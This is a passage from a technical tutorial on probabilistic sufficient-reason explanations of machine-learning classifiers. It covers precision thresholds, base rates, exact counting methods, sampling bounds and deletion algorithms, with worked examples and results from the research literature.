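| texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 98.5% |
| dermatology (skin diseases) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 98.8% |
| letter (images of letters) | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 97.7% |
| soybean (plant diseases) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 98.1% |

On spambase, allowing 5% exceptions halved the average explanation size, and allowing 10% cut it by two thirds. On letter and soybean, even allowing 10% removed at most half a feature from the average explanation. The three datasets at the top have only two classes, and their explanations shrank by 18% to 68% between δ = 1 and δ = 0.9, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four, which have more classes. Seven datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible reason. With two classes,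 at least one has a base rate of 1/2 or more, so the precision needs to rise less to reach the threshold. With 26 letters, a random input rarely gets any particular one, and the explanation must rule out 25 alternatives.

The last column shows that explanations often have a higher precision than δ requires. On dermatology, explanations for δ = 0.9 have an average precision of 98.8%, because dropping one more feature would usually bring the precision below 0.9. Reporting an explanation's actual precision is therefore better than reporting the requested δ.

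The same authors tested decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin, on six datasets with up to 100 instances each. On five of the six, lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 shortened the average reason by at most 0.2 features. On one of these five, corral, every instance needed three features at δ = 1 and δ = 0.95, but only two at δ = 0.9.

Naive Bayes classifiers showed a more gradual trade-off. On a dataset of mushrooms, strict explanations had 10.7 features on average. Izza and colleagues shortened those with more than four features by removing features one at a time as long as the precision stayed at δ or above. The final explanation had four features or fewer for 18% of instances at δ = 0.98, 54% at 0.95, 65% at 0.93 and 76% at 0.9. They concluded from such results that 0.95 is a good threshold for these classifiers. Since the gain varies so much between models,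 it makes sense to compute the explanation at several values of δ before choosing one.

### The base-rate trap

A short explanation can also be a sign that δ is too low. If δ is at or below the base rate, the smallest δ-sufficient reason is the empty set, which explains nothing.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan only if the applicant meets all five of its yes/no conditions. It refuses 31 of the 32 possible profiles, so refusals have a base rate of 97%. One applicant meets every condition except the one on debt. The strict explanation is the single feature of high debts, which guarantees a refusal. Relaxing the requirement to δ = 0.95 loses this explanation, because the base rate already exceeds the threshold and a search for the smallest explanation returns no features. A search for any δ-sufficient reason could return the applicant's shoe size, which the model ignores, because fixing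 it leaves the precision at 97%.

The base rate depends only on the class, so if the trap affects one decision, it affects every decision in the same class. The base rates of the classes add up to 1, so when δ is above 1/2 the trap can affect at most one class. In the lender's model, approvals have a base rate of only 1/32. At δ = 0.95, the explanation of an approval keeps all five features, because any four give a precision of only 1/2.

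A δ just above the base rate isn't much better. If a model refuses 94% of all profiles, an explanation with a precision of 95% gives a refused applicant almost no information. Izza and colleagues do not report base rates. None of their smallest explanations for decision trees was empty, so every base rate was below δ. But a one-feature explanation for an email at δ = 0.9 is much more informative if the base rate was 50% than if it was 88%.

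The remedy is to compute the base rate before choosing δ, set δ well above it, and report how far the explanation raises the precision above the base rate. The base rate and the precision must use the same distribution, because a class that is rare in the data may cover most uniform completions. Exact base rates can be hard to compute, even for linear models, but running the model on a few thousand random inputs gives a good estimate.

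In the 1,000-feature example, the base rate is almost exactly 1/2, since the model cannot reach 1,250 without the first feature. Fixing that feature raises the precision by nearly 50 percentage points, so the short explanation is a good one. In the four-feature example, fixing features 1 and 2 raises the precision from 5/16 to 3/4.

When the base rate is high, even the best explanation can raise the precision by only a few points. High debts raise it from 97% to 100% in the lender's model. Here it helps to report the share of exceptions that the explanation removes:

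(precision − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

This is 100% for high debts, 0% for shoe size, and 17% for an explanation that raises the precision from 94% to 95%.

### What a high precision leaves open

A precision below 1, even one far above the base rate, means that some completions change the decision, but it does not show which ones. In the four-feature example, the instance is (1,1,0,1), and {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} all have a precision of 3/4. Their exceptions are (1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,1) and (1,0,0,1), respectively. The first and third differ from the instance in one feature, and the second differs in two. Someone who sees only the precision therefore cannot tell whether changing a single feature would reverse the decision.

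The person may most want to know the exceptions. In the earlier example, "short credit history" has a uniform precision of 97%. The other 3% are the profiles that meet all five of the model's further conditions, which is the only way an applicant with a short credit history can get the loan. A bank could add this to the explanation in one sentence. When the exceptions have no such simple description, the bank could at least show the one closest to the applicant's profile.

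Exceptions can be rare and still very numerous. In the 1,000-feature example, more than 10^240 completions of the one-feature explanation fall into the other class. Random sampling would in practice never find one, but a person who can choose the free features can produce one by setting 750 of the 999 light ones to 0. Precision measures how often the decision stays the same when the free features vary at random. If somebody might choose them to change the decision, only δ = 1 guarantees that it will hold.

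### How many features people can use

The case for accepting exceptions assumes that people can make better use of shorter explanations. Researchers often specify how many features a person can handle. Izza and colleagues put the limit at 7 ± 2, and chose targets of nine, seven and four features for their naive Bayes explanations. The range of 7 ± 2 and the limit of nine that Subercaseaux and colleagues mention both come from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956).

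Miller wrote about perception and memory, not explanations. He described a limit on each and warned against treating the two as one. When stimuli differ in only one respect, such as the pitch of a tone, people can reliably tell apart about seven categories. People can also repeat back a list of about seven items after hearing it once, though the number varies from about nine for binary digits to about five for short words. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was only a coincidence. The memory limit applies to "chunks", or familiar units, and people can learn to form larger ones. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced recoding binary digits in groups until he could repeat about 40 of them. A loan officer may likewise see low income, no savings and high debts as one item, "weak finances". An applicant who has the explanation in writing doesn't need to memorize it.

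Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked 600 people online to check whether a recommendation followed from rules about an alien's food preferences or medical treatment. In the part of the study that varied length, the rules took up two, six or ten lines. Each additional line added more than three seconds to the average response time, so people took almost half a minute longer with ten lines than with two. They also rated longer explanations as worse, though their accuracy fell only slightly.

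Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and added two tasks: working out a suitable recommendation, and judging whether a change in one input would make a given recommendation right or wrong. Length mattered less this time, with each extra line adding about one second to response times. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. None of the changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, possibly because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. That is another reason to state important exceptions instead of leaving readers to work them out.

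These results support preferring shorter explanations, but not a limit of seven or nine features. Response times rose with length, and neither study found a length beyond which people could no longer cope. Both studies used sets of rules covering many situations, whereas a δ-sufficient reason is a single list of feature values. Other research is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which people predicted a housing-price model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer, but also work in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

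Neither experiment varied a probability, so they don't show how much precision people would give up for a shorter list. Subercaseaux and colleagues think a customer would rather accept a slightly lower δ than a longer explanation. This is plausible, but it is an assumption. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists the number of chunks in an explanation and people's understanding of uncertainty among the factors that may affect its usefulness. A reader who takes "95%" to mean "always" may be worse off with a short probabilistic explanation than with a long strict one.

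One can also fix the number of features first and search for the best set of that size, as Wang and colleagues did. If an applicant can be expected to read four items, the lender can look for the set of four with the highest precision and report that precision next to the base rate. The lender then doesn't have to guess a suitable δ in advance, and if the best four items still leave too many exceptions, the lender can check what a fifth would add.

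## Measuring the probability for a given set of features

Calling a set of features a δ-sufficient reason requires checking its precision. Counting the completions that keep the prediction gives an exact answer but, as Koriche and colleagues note, typically requires access to the model's internals. Running the model on a random sample of completions works for any model but leaves some error. Counting is quick for a decision tree but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for neural networks in general.

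### Counting the leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the completions can be counted leaf by leaf without counting any twice. Izza and colleagues do this with a product that has one factor for each feature:

- For a free feature that the path to the leaf tests, the factor is the number of values the path allows.
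- For a free feature that the path does not test, it is the number of values the feature has.
- For a kept feature, it is 0 if the path rules out the instance's value, and 1 otherwise.

The precision is the total for the leaves with the right class, divided by the total for all leaves.

The example is the tree from the first section, which has 32 possible inputs. Features 1 and 2 can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and feature 3 can be 1 or 2. The instance is (4, 4, 2), which reaches the third leaf in the table.

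| Condition for reaching the leaf | Right class? | Nothing kept | Feature 3 kept | Feature 1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 ≥ 2 | yes | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 × 3 × 2 = 0 |
| x1 ≥ 2, x2 = 1 | yes | 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |
| x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≥ 2, x3 = 2 | yes | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | no | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 1 × 2 = 0 |
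| x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≥ 2, x3 = 1 | no | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | 3 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |
| **Precision** | | 21/32 | 15/16 | 5/8 |

Keeping feature 3 raises the precision from the base rate of 66% to 94%, because it rules out the last leaf, which holds nine of the 11 inputs in the wrong class. Keeping feature 1 instead lowers the precision slightly, to 62.5%.

The number of multiplications grows with the number of leaves times the number of features. A tree with 1,000 leaves and 50 yes/no features needs about 50,000 multiplications, although the features have more than 10^15 possible combinations. If the features are independent but some values are more likely than others, the same method works after replacing the number of allowed values with their total probability.

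### Diagrams and circuits that allow fast counting

In a decision diagram, branches can rejoin, so even a small diagram may contain too many paths to list. Izza and colleagues instead work upward from the leaves and store one number for each node. They store counts, but the method is easier to describe with probabilities. A leaf gets 1 if it has the right class and 0 if not. A node that tests a free feature gets the average of its children's numbers, and a node that tests a kept feature gets the number of the child that the instance's value leads to. The root's number is the precision.

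In the four-feature example from the first section, keeping features 1 and 2 fixes x1 and x2 at 1. The class is then 1 if x3 is 1, and otherwise depends on x4. The node for x4 gets 1/2, and the node for x3 gets the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4, the same probability we found earlier by listing completions.

The averages are correct only if no path tests the same feature twice, because the result of a second test would not be random. Ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which test features in the same order on every path, meet this condition. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that fast counting is also possible for free binary decision diagrams, where the order may differ between paths but no path repeats a feature.

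Some logical circuits allow fast counting too. The best known are circuits in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF), which combine features and negated features with "and" and "or". Parts joined by "and" must share no features, so their probabilities can be multiplied, and parts joined by "or" must never be true together, so their probabilities can be added.

The formula in the four-feature example breaks the first restriction, because its three brackets share features. Each bracket is true with probability 3/4, and multiplying these gives 27/64, or 42%, while the true base rate is 5/16, or 31%. The following formula is equivalent and satisfies both restrictions:

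(x1 and x2 and (x3 or (not x3 and x4))) or (not x1 and not x3 and x4)

Its probability is 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/8 = 5/16, as it should be. Fixing features 1 and 2 at 1 means setting the probabilities of x1 and x2 to 1, which gives 3/4 + 0 = 3/4.

Wäldchen and colleagues also list sentential decision diagrams, a special kind of d-DNNF, among the forms that allow efficient counting. Using these forms requires first translating the classifier into one of them, which can make it exponentially larger. If counting is hard for the original classifier, a fast translation is impossible, because it would make the counting easy.

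### A table for naive Bayes and linear models

A linear model adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. A two-class naive Bayes classifier does the same once we take the logarithms of its probabilities, which turns a product into a sum. Each value of each feature then has its own weight. Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, convert these weights to whole numbers and count by dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers.

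Let C(k, r) be the number of ways to choose values for the first k features so that their weights add up to at most r. If feature k takes a value with weight w, the earlier features can use at most r − w. Therefore

C(k, r) = sum, over the possible values of feature k, of C(k − 1, r − w)

where C(0, r) is 1 if r is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For a kept feature, the sum has only one term, the one for the instance's value.

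In their example, four features each have the value 1, 2 or 3, and the classifier returns class 1 if the values add up to at least 8. We can turn "at least" into "at most" by giving each value v a weight of 4 − v. The classifier then returns class 1 if the four weights add up to at most 8.

| C(k, r) | r = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
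| k = 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 26 |
| k = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 31 | 50 |

The last entry is C(4, 8) = C(3, 7) + C(3, 6) + C(3, 5) = 23 + 17 + 10 = 50, so 50 of the 81 inputs are in class 1, a base rate of 62%. The published table misprints C(3, 8) as 16 instead of 26, but this doesn't affect the answer because C(4, 8) doesn't use that entry.

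Suppose an instance in class 1 has x2 = 1 and x4 = 3, and the explanation keeps these two values. To stay in class 1, the other two features must add up to at least 4, which six of their nine combinations do. The precision is therefore 67%, only slightly above the base rate.

The table has one row for each feature and one column for each total up to the limit, so the running time depends on how large the weights are. One more decimal place in the weights makes the whole numbers ten times as large and the table ten times as wide. Weights with 20 digits could require a table with around 10^20 columns. Computer scientists call such a method pseudo-polynomial, because it is fast when the numbers are small but can be slow when they are large, even if they have only 20 digits.

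Izza and Marques-Silva therefore round to a few decimal places. Their classifiers lost no accuracy with four decimal places and a negligible amount with three. But the precision of an explanation can be more sensitive to rounding than the accuracy of the classifier. In one of their small examples, a classifier predicts whether a person is young from which of five radio stations the person likes. For a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5, the explanation that keeps these two facts has a precision of 7/8. One of the seven completions that keep the prediction clears the threshold by only 0.12, so a rounding error larger than that could lower the precision to 6/8.

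When the weights are small whole numbers, they don't need to be rounded. For the 1,000-feature model in the previous section, a table with about two million entries is enough to count the exceptions exactly.

### Where exact counting is hard

Barceló and colleagues proved that counting completions is #P-complete for linear models and neural networks. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as the assignments that make a logical formula true. A #P-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that counting is also #P-complete for both types of model when the count covers all instances instead of one.

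For linear models, measuring this probability is as hard as counting the sets of items that fit in a bag with a weight limit. The table method doesn't contradict this, because the hard cases have weights with many digits.

Lowering δ below 1 therefore makes an explanation of a linear model harder to check, even though the explanation may be shorter. To check whether a set is strictly sufficient, one can give every free feature its least favorable value and run the model once. If that completion keeps the class, every other completion does too. A single completion is not enough to determine precision. For neural networks, even the strict check is coNP-complete, roughly as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, and researchers believe that counting the completions that keep the class is harder still.

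An argument by Izza and colleagues shows that if we could check whether the precision reaches δ, for every δ, we could also count the inputs that have the class. We would first check whether the empty set reaches δ = 1/2, then try 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and continue halving the interval. With d yes/no features, about d checks determine exactly how many of the 2^d inputs have the class.

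Checking a single, fixed δ is hard too. Wäldchen and colleagues show that it is PP-hard for general logical circuits, for any δ strictly between 0 and 1. PP is the class of yes/no problems that ask whether more than half of all candidate solutions pass a quick check. The hardness holds for every such δ because extra random features can shift the threshold. For example, if a circuit outputs 1 only when an added coin toss also comes up heads, its probability of outputting 1 is halved, and a question about 1/2 becomes a question about 1/4. The result extends to neural networks because even those whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 can reproduce such circuits.

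These theorems describe the worst case, and an approximate count is often feasible. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, translate random forests and binarized neural networks (whose weights and signals take only two values) into logical formulas. One of their two algorithms then uses approximate model counting, and the other uses sampling. Approximate counters typically add random constraints that divide the solutions into groups of roughly equal size, count one group and multiply by the number of groups. Their error is a percentage of the count, so they can measure very rare exceptions that sampling would miss. But they still need the model's internals and a solver that can handle the formula.

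### Estimating the precision by sampling

To estimate the precision, draw M random completions, run the model on each and calculate the share that keep the prediction. The estimate is right on average, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it is far off:

Pr(|estimate − precision| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²M)

To make the chance of an error larger than t at most γ, it is therefore enough to take

M = ln(2/γ) / (2t²)

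For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and γ is 0.05. The formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 samples after rounding up.

| Largest error allowed | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,521 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 |

More confidence is cheap, but more accuracy is expensive: an error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples.

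The formula does not depend on the number of features, because each sample gives only a yes or a no regardless of how many features there are.

Subercaseaux and colleagues explain that sampling is easy while exact counting is hard because the hardness comes from demanding an error as small as about 2^(−d). For 30 features, the formula would then require about 2 × 10^18 samples. Trying all the completions would be much faster, since there are at most about a billion.

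The formula is also conservative, because it has to cover a precision of 1/2, where estimates vary most. If the true precision is 0.95, about 1,800 samples are usually enough for an error of at most 0.01. Nobody knows the true precision in advance, but one can compute a tighter margin of error from the results. For example, if 299 samples all keep the prediction, one can be 95% confident that the precision is above 0.99, because a precision of 0.99 or lower would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

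Hoeffding's inequality is not limited to uniform completion. It holds for any distribution, provided that the samples are independent draws from it.

### When the precision is very close to δ

Sampling can give an accurate estimate and still fail to show whether a set reaches the threshold. Suppose δ is 0.95 and an estimate from 18,445 samples is 0.952. With a margin of 0.01, the true precision could be from 0.942 to 0.962.

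More samples narrow the range, but the precision can be too close to δ for any practical number of samples to show which side it is on. With 20 free yes/no features, there are 1,048,576 completions. The precision is just above 0.95 if 996,148 of them keep the prediction, and just below if 996,147 do. Telling these two cases apart with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality would take about eight trillion samples.

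Wäldchen and colleagues relax the problem by introducing a gap, written here as g. They require a correct answer only for sets whose precision is either at least δ or below δ − g. For sets in between, either answer is acceptable. The test draws 2 ln(3)/g² samples, rounded up, and accepts the set if the estimate is at least δ − g/2, the middle of the gap. A wrong answer occurs only if the estimate is off by at least g/2, which has probability at most one in three by Hoeffding's inequality.

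With δ = 0.95 and a gap of g = 0.02, the test takes 5,494 samples and accepts any set with an estimate of at least 0.94. Reducing the chance of error from 1/3 to 1/20 takes 14,979 samples. Allowing the gap moves the check from PP to BPP, the class of yes/no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can answer with a limited chance of error, but choosing which features to keep remains hard.

If a set's precision falls in the gap, either accepting or rejecting it counts as correct, so a set that passes this test may have a precision of 0.935. A lender that wants to promise 95% should move the whole gap above 0.95, for instance by accepting only sets with an estimate of at least 0.96. It will then reject some sets that do reach 95%, and may have to give a slightly longer explanation.

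Subercaseaux and colleagues instead pick the threshold at random from a small interval around δ, which makes it unlikely to fall very close to the precision of any set they test.

### Measuring a chosen set again on fresh samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a set chosen before the samples are drawn, but a search for a good explanation usually estimates the precision of many sets and then picks one because its estimate is high. The chosen set's estimate tends to be too high, because sets whose precision is overestimated by chance are more likely to be picked.

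Suppose a program compares 100 sets that all have a true precision of 90%, and draws 100 completions for each. Each set has about a 6% chance of getting an estimate of 95% or more. The chance that at least one set gets such an estimate is 99.7%. More than half the time, the best estimate is 97% or higher, and the program would then report a precision of at least 97% for a set whose true precision is 90%.

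The remedy is to draw new completions for the chosen set and estimate the probability from these alone. In the example, the new estimate will be 90% on average, with only a 6% chance of reaching 95%. Including the old samples would bias the estimate, because they are the reason the set was chosen. With 18,445 new samples, the margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence is valid again, however many sets the search tried.

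Another solution is to take enough samples to make the original estimates accurate for all the sets at once. If there are N candidate sets, replacing γ with γ/N in the formula ensures that all the estimates are within the margin with the intended confidence. Each set then needs 41,471 samples instead of 18,445 if there are 100 sets, and 87,522 if there are a million. This is useful when a search must rely on its estimates along the way, but it requires a limit on the number of sets before the search begins.

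If the chosen set fails the second measurement and the program keeps trying other sets until one passes, it is again favoring sets that pass by luck, even though the samples are fresh. It should either make only one attempt or divide γ among the attempts.

Where exact counting is possible, it can be used to check sampling. Izza and colleagues ran Anchors, the sampling-based method described earlier, on decision trees with uniformly distributed data and a target precision of 95%, then calculated the exact precision of its explanations by counting. The average was below 95% on six of the seven datasets. It was 94% for the census records, 66% for the images of letters and 32% for the texture dataset. Part of the reason may be that Anchors selects sets of features for their high estimates. Another may be that it generates its own samples, which need not follow the uniform distribution used in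 the count.

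## Removing features until none can be dropped

Once a program can measure the precision of any set of features, the simplest way to find a short explanation is to start with too many features and remove them one at a time:

1. Start with S, the set of all features of the instance.
2. Go through the features in some order. For each feature i, measure the precision of S without i.
3. If that precision is at least δ, remove i from S for good. Otherwise keep it.
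4. Return S after testing the last feature.

This is the deletion algorithm. With 50 features it takes 50 measurements, although there are more than 10^15 sets to choose from. The resulting set always has a precision of at least δ, because the algorithm starts from the whole instance, which has a precision of 1, and never makes a removal that brings the precision below δ. Izza and colleagues mention that some authors find the idea implicit in 19th-century works such as John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic*.

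The algorithm can also start from a strict sufficient reason, which is often quick to find and leaves fewer features to test.

### Why it works at δ = 1

For strict explanations, the result is always subset-minimal. Let S be the final set and i any feature in it. When the algorithm tested i, the current set R contained S, and the algorithm kept i because R without i was not sufficient. If S without i were sufficient, R without i would be too, since adding features to a strict sufficient reason leaves it sufficient. So no single feature can be removed from S without losing sufficiency.

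Any proper subset T of S lacks at least one feature i of S, so T is contained in S without i. If T were sufficient, S without i would be sufficient too, which we have just ruled out.

Both halves of the proof assume that adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. This can be false when δ is below 1, and the two halves then fail in different ways.

### Two failures below δ = 1

The first failure is that a feature may become removable after the algorithm has tested and kept it. This happens with M(x) = x1 or not x2, the instance (1, 1) and δ = 3/4. Without feature 1, only x2 = 1 is fixed and the precision is 1/2, so the algorithm keeps feature 1. Without feature 2, the precision is 1, so the algorithm drops feature 2 and returns {1}. But three of the four possible inputs are in class 1, so the empty set has a precision of 3/4 and feature 1 could now be dropped too.

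This example shows that the single pass does not always produce a locally minimal set, although Izza and colleagues present it as a way to compute one. The version in Arenas and colleagues starts again from the first feature after every removal and stops only when a full pass removes nothing, so its result is always locally minimal. With d features, it takes at most d(d + 1)/2 measurements, or 1,275 for 50 features.

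Restarting does not fix the second failure, which is that a locally minimal set may contain a much smaller set that also reaches δ. Arenas and colleagues show this with a small decision tree whose output is positive unless exactly two of the three features are 1. The instance is (1, 1, 1), which is positive.

| Features kept | Positive completions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 5/8 |
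| any one | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| any two | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 1 |

At δ = 5/8, removing any one feature from the full set lowers the precision to 1/2. The algorithm therefore stops at once and returns all three features, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

This problem can also occur when δ is not equal to the base rate. Suppose a model with 11 features gives a positive output exactly when feature 11 is 1 and the number of 1s among the first ten features is not nine. In the instance being explained, every feature is 1. Removing any single feature from the full set lowers the precision to 1/2, so at δ = 0.95 deletion keeps all 11. Yet feature 11 alone has a precision of 1014/1024, or about 99%, against a base rate of 49.5%.

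*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the fraction that defines precision. Freeing a feature increases the number of completions, but it can also increase the number that keep the class. With yes/no features, the number of completions doubles, so precision rises whenever the number that keep the class more than doubles. In the three-feature example, going from one kept feature to none raises the completions from four to eight and the positive ones from two to five.

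### Counting exceptions among all inputs

The same paper proposes restoring the guarantee by having the threshold limit the share of *all inputs* that agree with the kept features but have a different class, instead of the share of *completions* that change the class. Keeping another feature can only remove inputs from this group, so the share never rises. The proof for δ = 1 then works again, and a single pass of deletion gives a subset-minimal set.

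However, the guarantee is much weaker. If an explanation keeps five yes/no features, its completions make up only 1/32 of all inputs, or about 3%. If exceptions may make up to 5% of all inputs, any five features qualify, even if nearly all their completions are in the wrong class.

The percentage of exceptions is easy to misread, as the paper's own example shows. Deletion with a limit of 3% reduces five features of a decision tree to two, and at most 2.7% of all inputs are exceptions, meaning that they have these two values but get a different prediction. Izza and colleagues conclude that more than 97% of the inputs with these two values keep the prediction. But only a quarter of all inputs have both values, and the path probabilities in the paper imply that between 5% and 11% of that quarter are exceptions, so the precision is below 95%.

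In experiments with decision trees trained on five datasets, the loss was sometimes far larger. With a limit of 1%, explanations for the kddcup dataset shrank from 11.4 features to 4.4 on average, but their average precision was only 54%. With a limit of 5%, it was 39%. On ann-thyroid, the 5% limit gave a precision of 95% with an average of 0.1 features, so most explanations were empty. The new measure makes the search easy, but users still need the precision to know how reliable an explanation is.

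### A run on a naive Bayes classifier

Izza and colleagues work through the ordinary algorithm with the radio-station classifier from the previous section. The classifier predicts that a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5 is young. With the paper's weights, it makes this prediction for only 11 of the 32 possible listeners, a base rate of 34%.

The threshold is δ = 0.85, and the run starts from {1, 2, 5}, a strict sufficient reason in which the listener likes station 1, dislikes station 2 and likes station 5.

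| Feature tested | Set without it | Precision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 5} | 6/8 = 0.75 | keep 1 |
| 2 | {1, 5} | 7/8 = 0.875 | remove 2 |
| 5 | {1} | 9/16 = 0.5625 | keep 5 |

The result is {1, 5}. We tested feature 1 before removing feature 2, so we should check feature 1 again. Stations 1 and 5 have identical weights, so {5} has the same precision as {1}. That precision is too low, so neither feature can be dropped.

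### The order of removal

The order in which features are tested can change the explanation and sometimes make it longer. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* includes a decision tree with three features where, at a threshold of 0.7, the set {3} has a precision of exactly 0.7 and {1, 2} has 0.75. If the program tests feature 3 first, it removes it because {1, 2} is enough. It can then remove neither feature 1 nor feature 2, so it returns {1, 2}. If the program tests features 1 and 2 first, it removes both and returns {3}. Izza and colleagues note that the first order misses the smallest explanation.

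A sensible order is to test the least useful features first. For decision trees, Izza and colleagues started with the features on the path the instance follows through the tree. They measured how much removing each one would reduce precision, and tested those with the smallest reduction first. For naive Bayes, they compared the weight of each feature's value in the instance with the weight of the value least favorable to the prediction, and tested the features with the smallest difference first. Testing features from first to last gave longer explanations in their preliminary experiments. In the radio example, the difference is 5.90 for station 2 and 6.43 for stations 1 and 5, so testing the smallest difference first would start with station 2 and arrive at the same pair.

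The result also depends on the starting set, because deletion can only return a subset of it. In the four-feature example from the first section, {1, 2, 4} is a strict sufficient reason. A run that starts there cannot return {3, 4}, even though no other pair has a higher precision than its 3/4.

### How often the shortcut suffices

Izza and colleagues tested how common such counterexamples are in trained models, using the seven decision trees described earlier. After each deletion run, they used a solver to check whether any smaller subset of the result also reached δ.

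At δ = 0.95 and δ = 0.9, between 96.4% and 100% of the results were subset-minimal, depending on the dataset. The share was 100% in nine of the 14 combinations of dataset and threshold. Deletion took at most 0.01 seconds on average, while finding a minimum explanation took between 0.35 and 18 seconds on average. The extra time shortened the explanations only slightly, by at most 0.2 features on average.

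Decision diagrams gave similar figures. At least 94.6% of the results were subset-minimal on each of the six datasets, and the average length was again within 0.2 features of the minimum.

These are good reasons to try deletion first, but they apply only to particular models. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal set for every decision tree and every δ, so deletion must fail to find one for some trees.

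### Models where the two notions agree

For two kinds of model with yes/no features, every locally minimal set is certain to be subset-minimal.

Subercaseaux and colleagues proved this for linear models with independent features, where each feature may have its own probability of being 1. In a linear model, the instance's value of a feature either helps the prediction or hurts it, whatever values the other features take. Therefore, neither keeping a helpful value nor freeing a harmful one ever lowers the precision.

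Now suppose that a locally minimal set S contains a smaller δ-sufficient set. Among all such smaller sets, let T be one that lacks as few features of S as possible. It must lack at least two, or S would not be locally minimal. Choose any feature that is in S but not in T:

- If its value helps, adding it to T keeps the precision at δ or above. The enlarged set is closer to S than T was, which contradicts the choice of T.
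- If its value hurts, removing it from S keeps the precision at δ or above, so S was not locally minimal after all.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such smaller set exists. The radio-station classifier is a linear model with yes/no features, so {1, 5} is subset-minimal as well as locally minimal.

Arenas and colleagues proved the same for monotone models under uniform completion. In a monotone model, changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. A loan model is monotone if each feature is a point in the applicant's favor, such as a steady job, and gaining one never turns an approval into a refusal. For an approved applicant, every 1 favors approval and every 0 counts against it, so the argument above applies again. One can save time by first removing all the 0s, which cannot lower the precision, and then making a single pass through the 1s. For monotone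 decision trees, where counting is fast, the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

Both proofs require that each value always helps or always hurts, which is not true in the three-feature counterexample. There, setting the third feature to 1 makes the output positive if the other two are both 1, but negative if only one of them is. When a feature's effect depends on the others in this way, the model may have locally minimal sets that are far too large.

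### Random forests and binarized networks

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* applies deletion to models for which exact counting is usually infeasible. Izza and colleagues explained the decisions of random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the class, using sampling and a threshold of 0.95. For binarized neural networks, they used approximate model counting, which is slower, and a threshold of 0.99. In preliminary tests, the two methods gave similar results at thresholds up to 0.97.

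Since one run makes many estimates, the algorithm divides the permitted risk of error among the features, as in the previous section. The final set's probability of fixing the decision may still fall slightly below the threshold, and estimation errors can also make the algorithm keep a feature it could have removed.

The sampling version was tested on decision trees, for which exact minimum explanations were known at a threshold of 0.9. On all eight datasets, the average length of its explanations was within 0.2 features of the minimum.

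They then explained random forests trained on 17 datasets. The table shows six of them, with average sizes before and after deletion.

| Dataset | Features | Strict explanation | After deletion | Average precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 96% | 6.59 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 97% | 5.40 |
| agaricus | 22 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 96% | 3.78 |
| soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 97% | 4.07 |
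| adult | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 97% | 0.99 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 99% | 0.38 |

Deletion removed 87% of the features in the strict explanation on ionosphere, but only 6% on parity5+5. The difference arises because parity5+5 is an artificial dataset whose class depends on whether an odd or even number of five features are 1, so freeing even one of the five makes both classes equally likely to be correct. Izza and colleagues do not report base rates, so we cannot tell how much of the reduction on the other datasets comes from one class covering most of the possible inputs.

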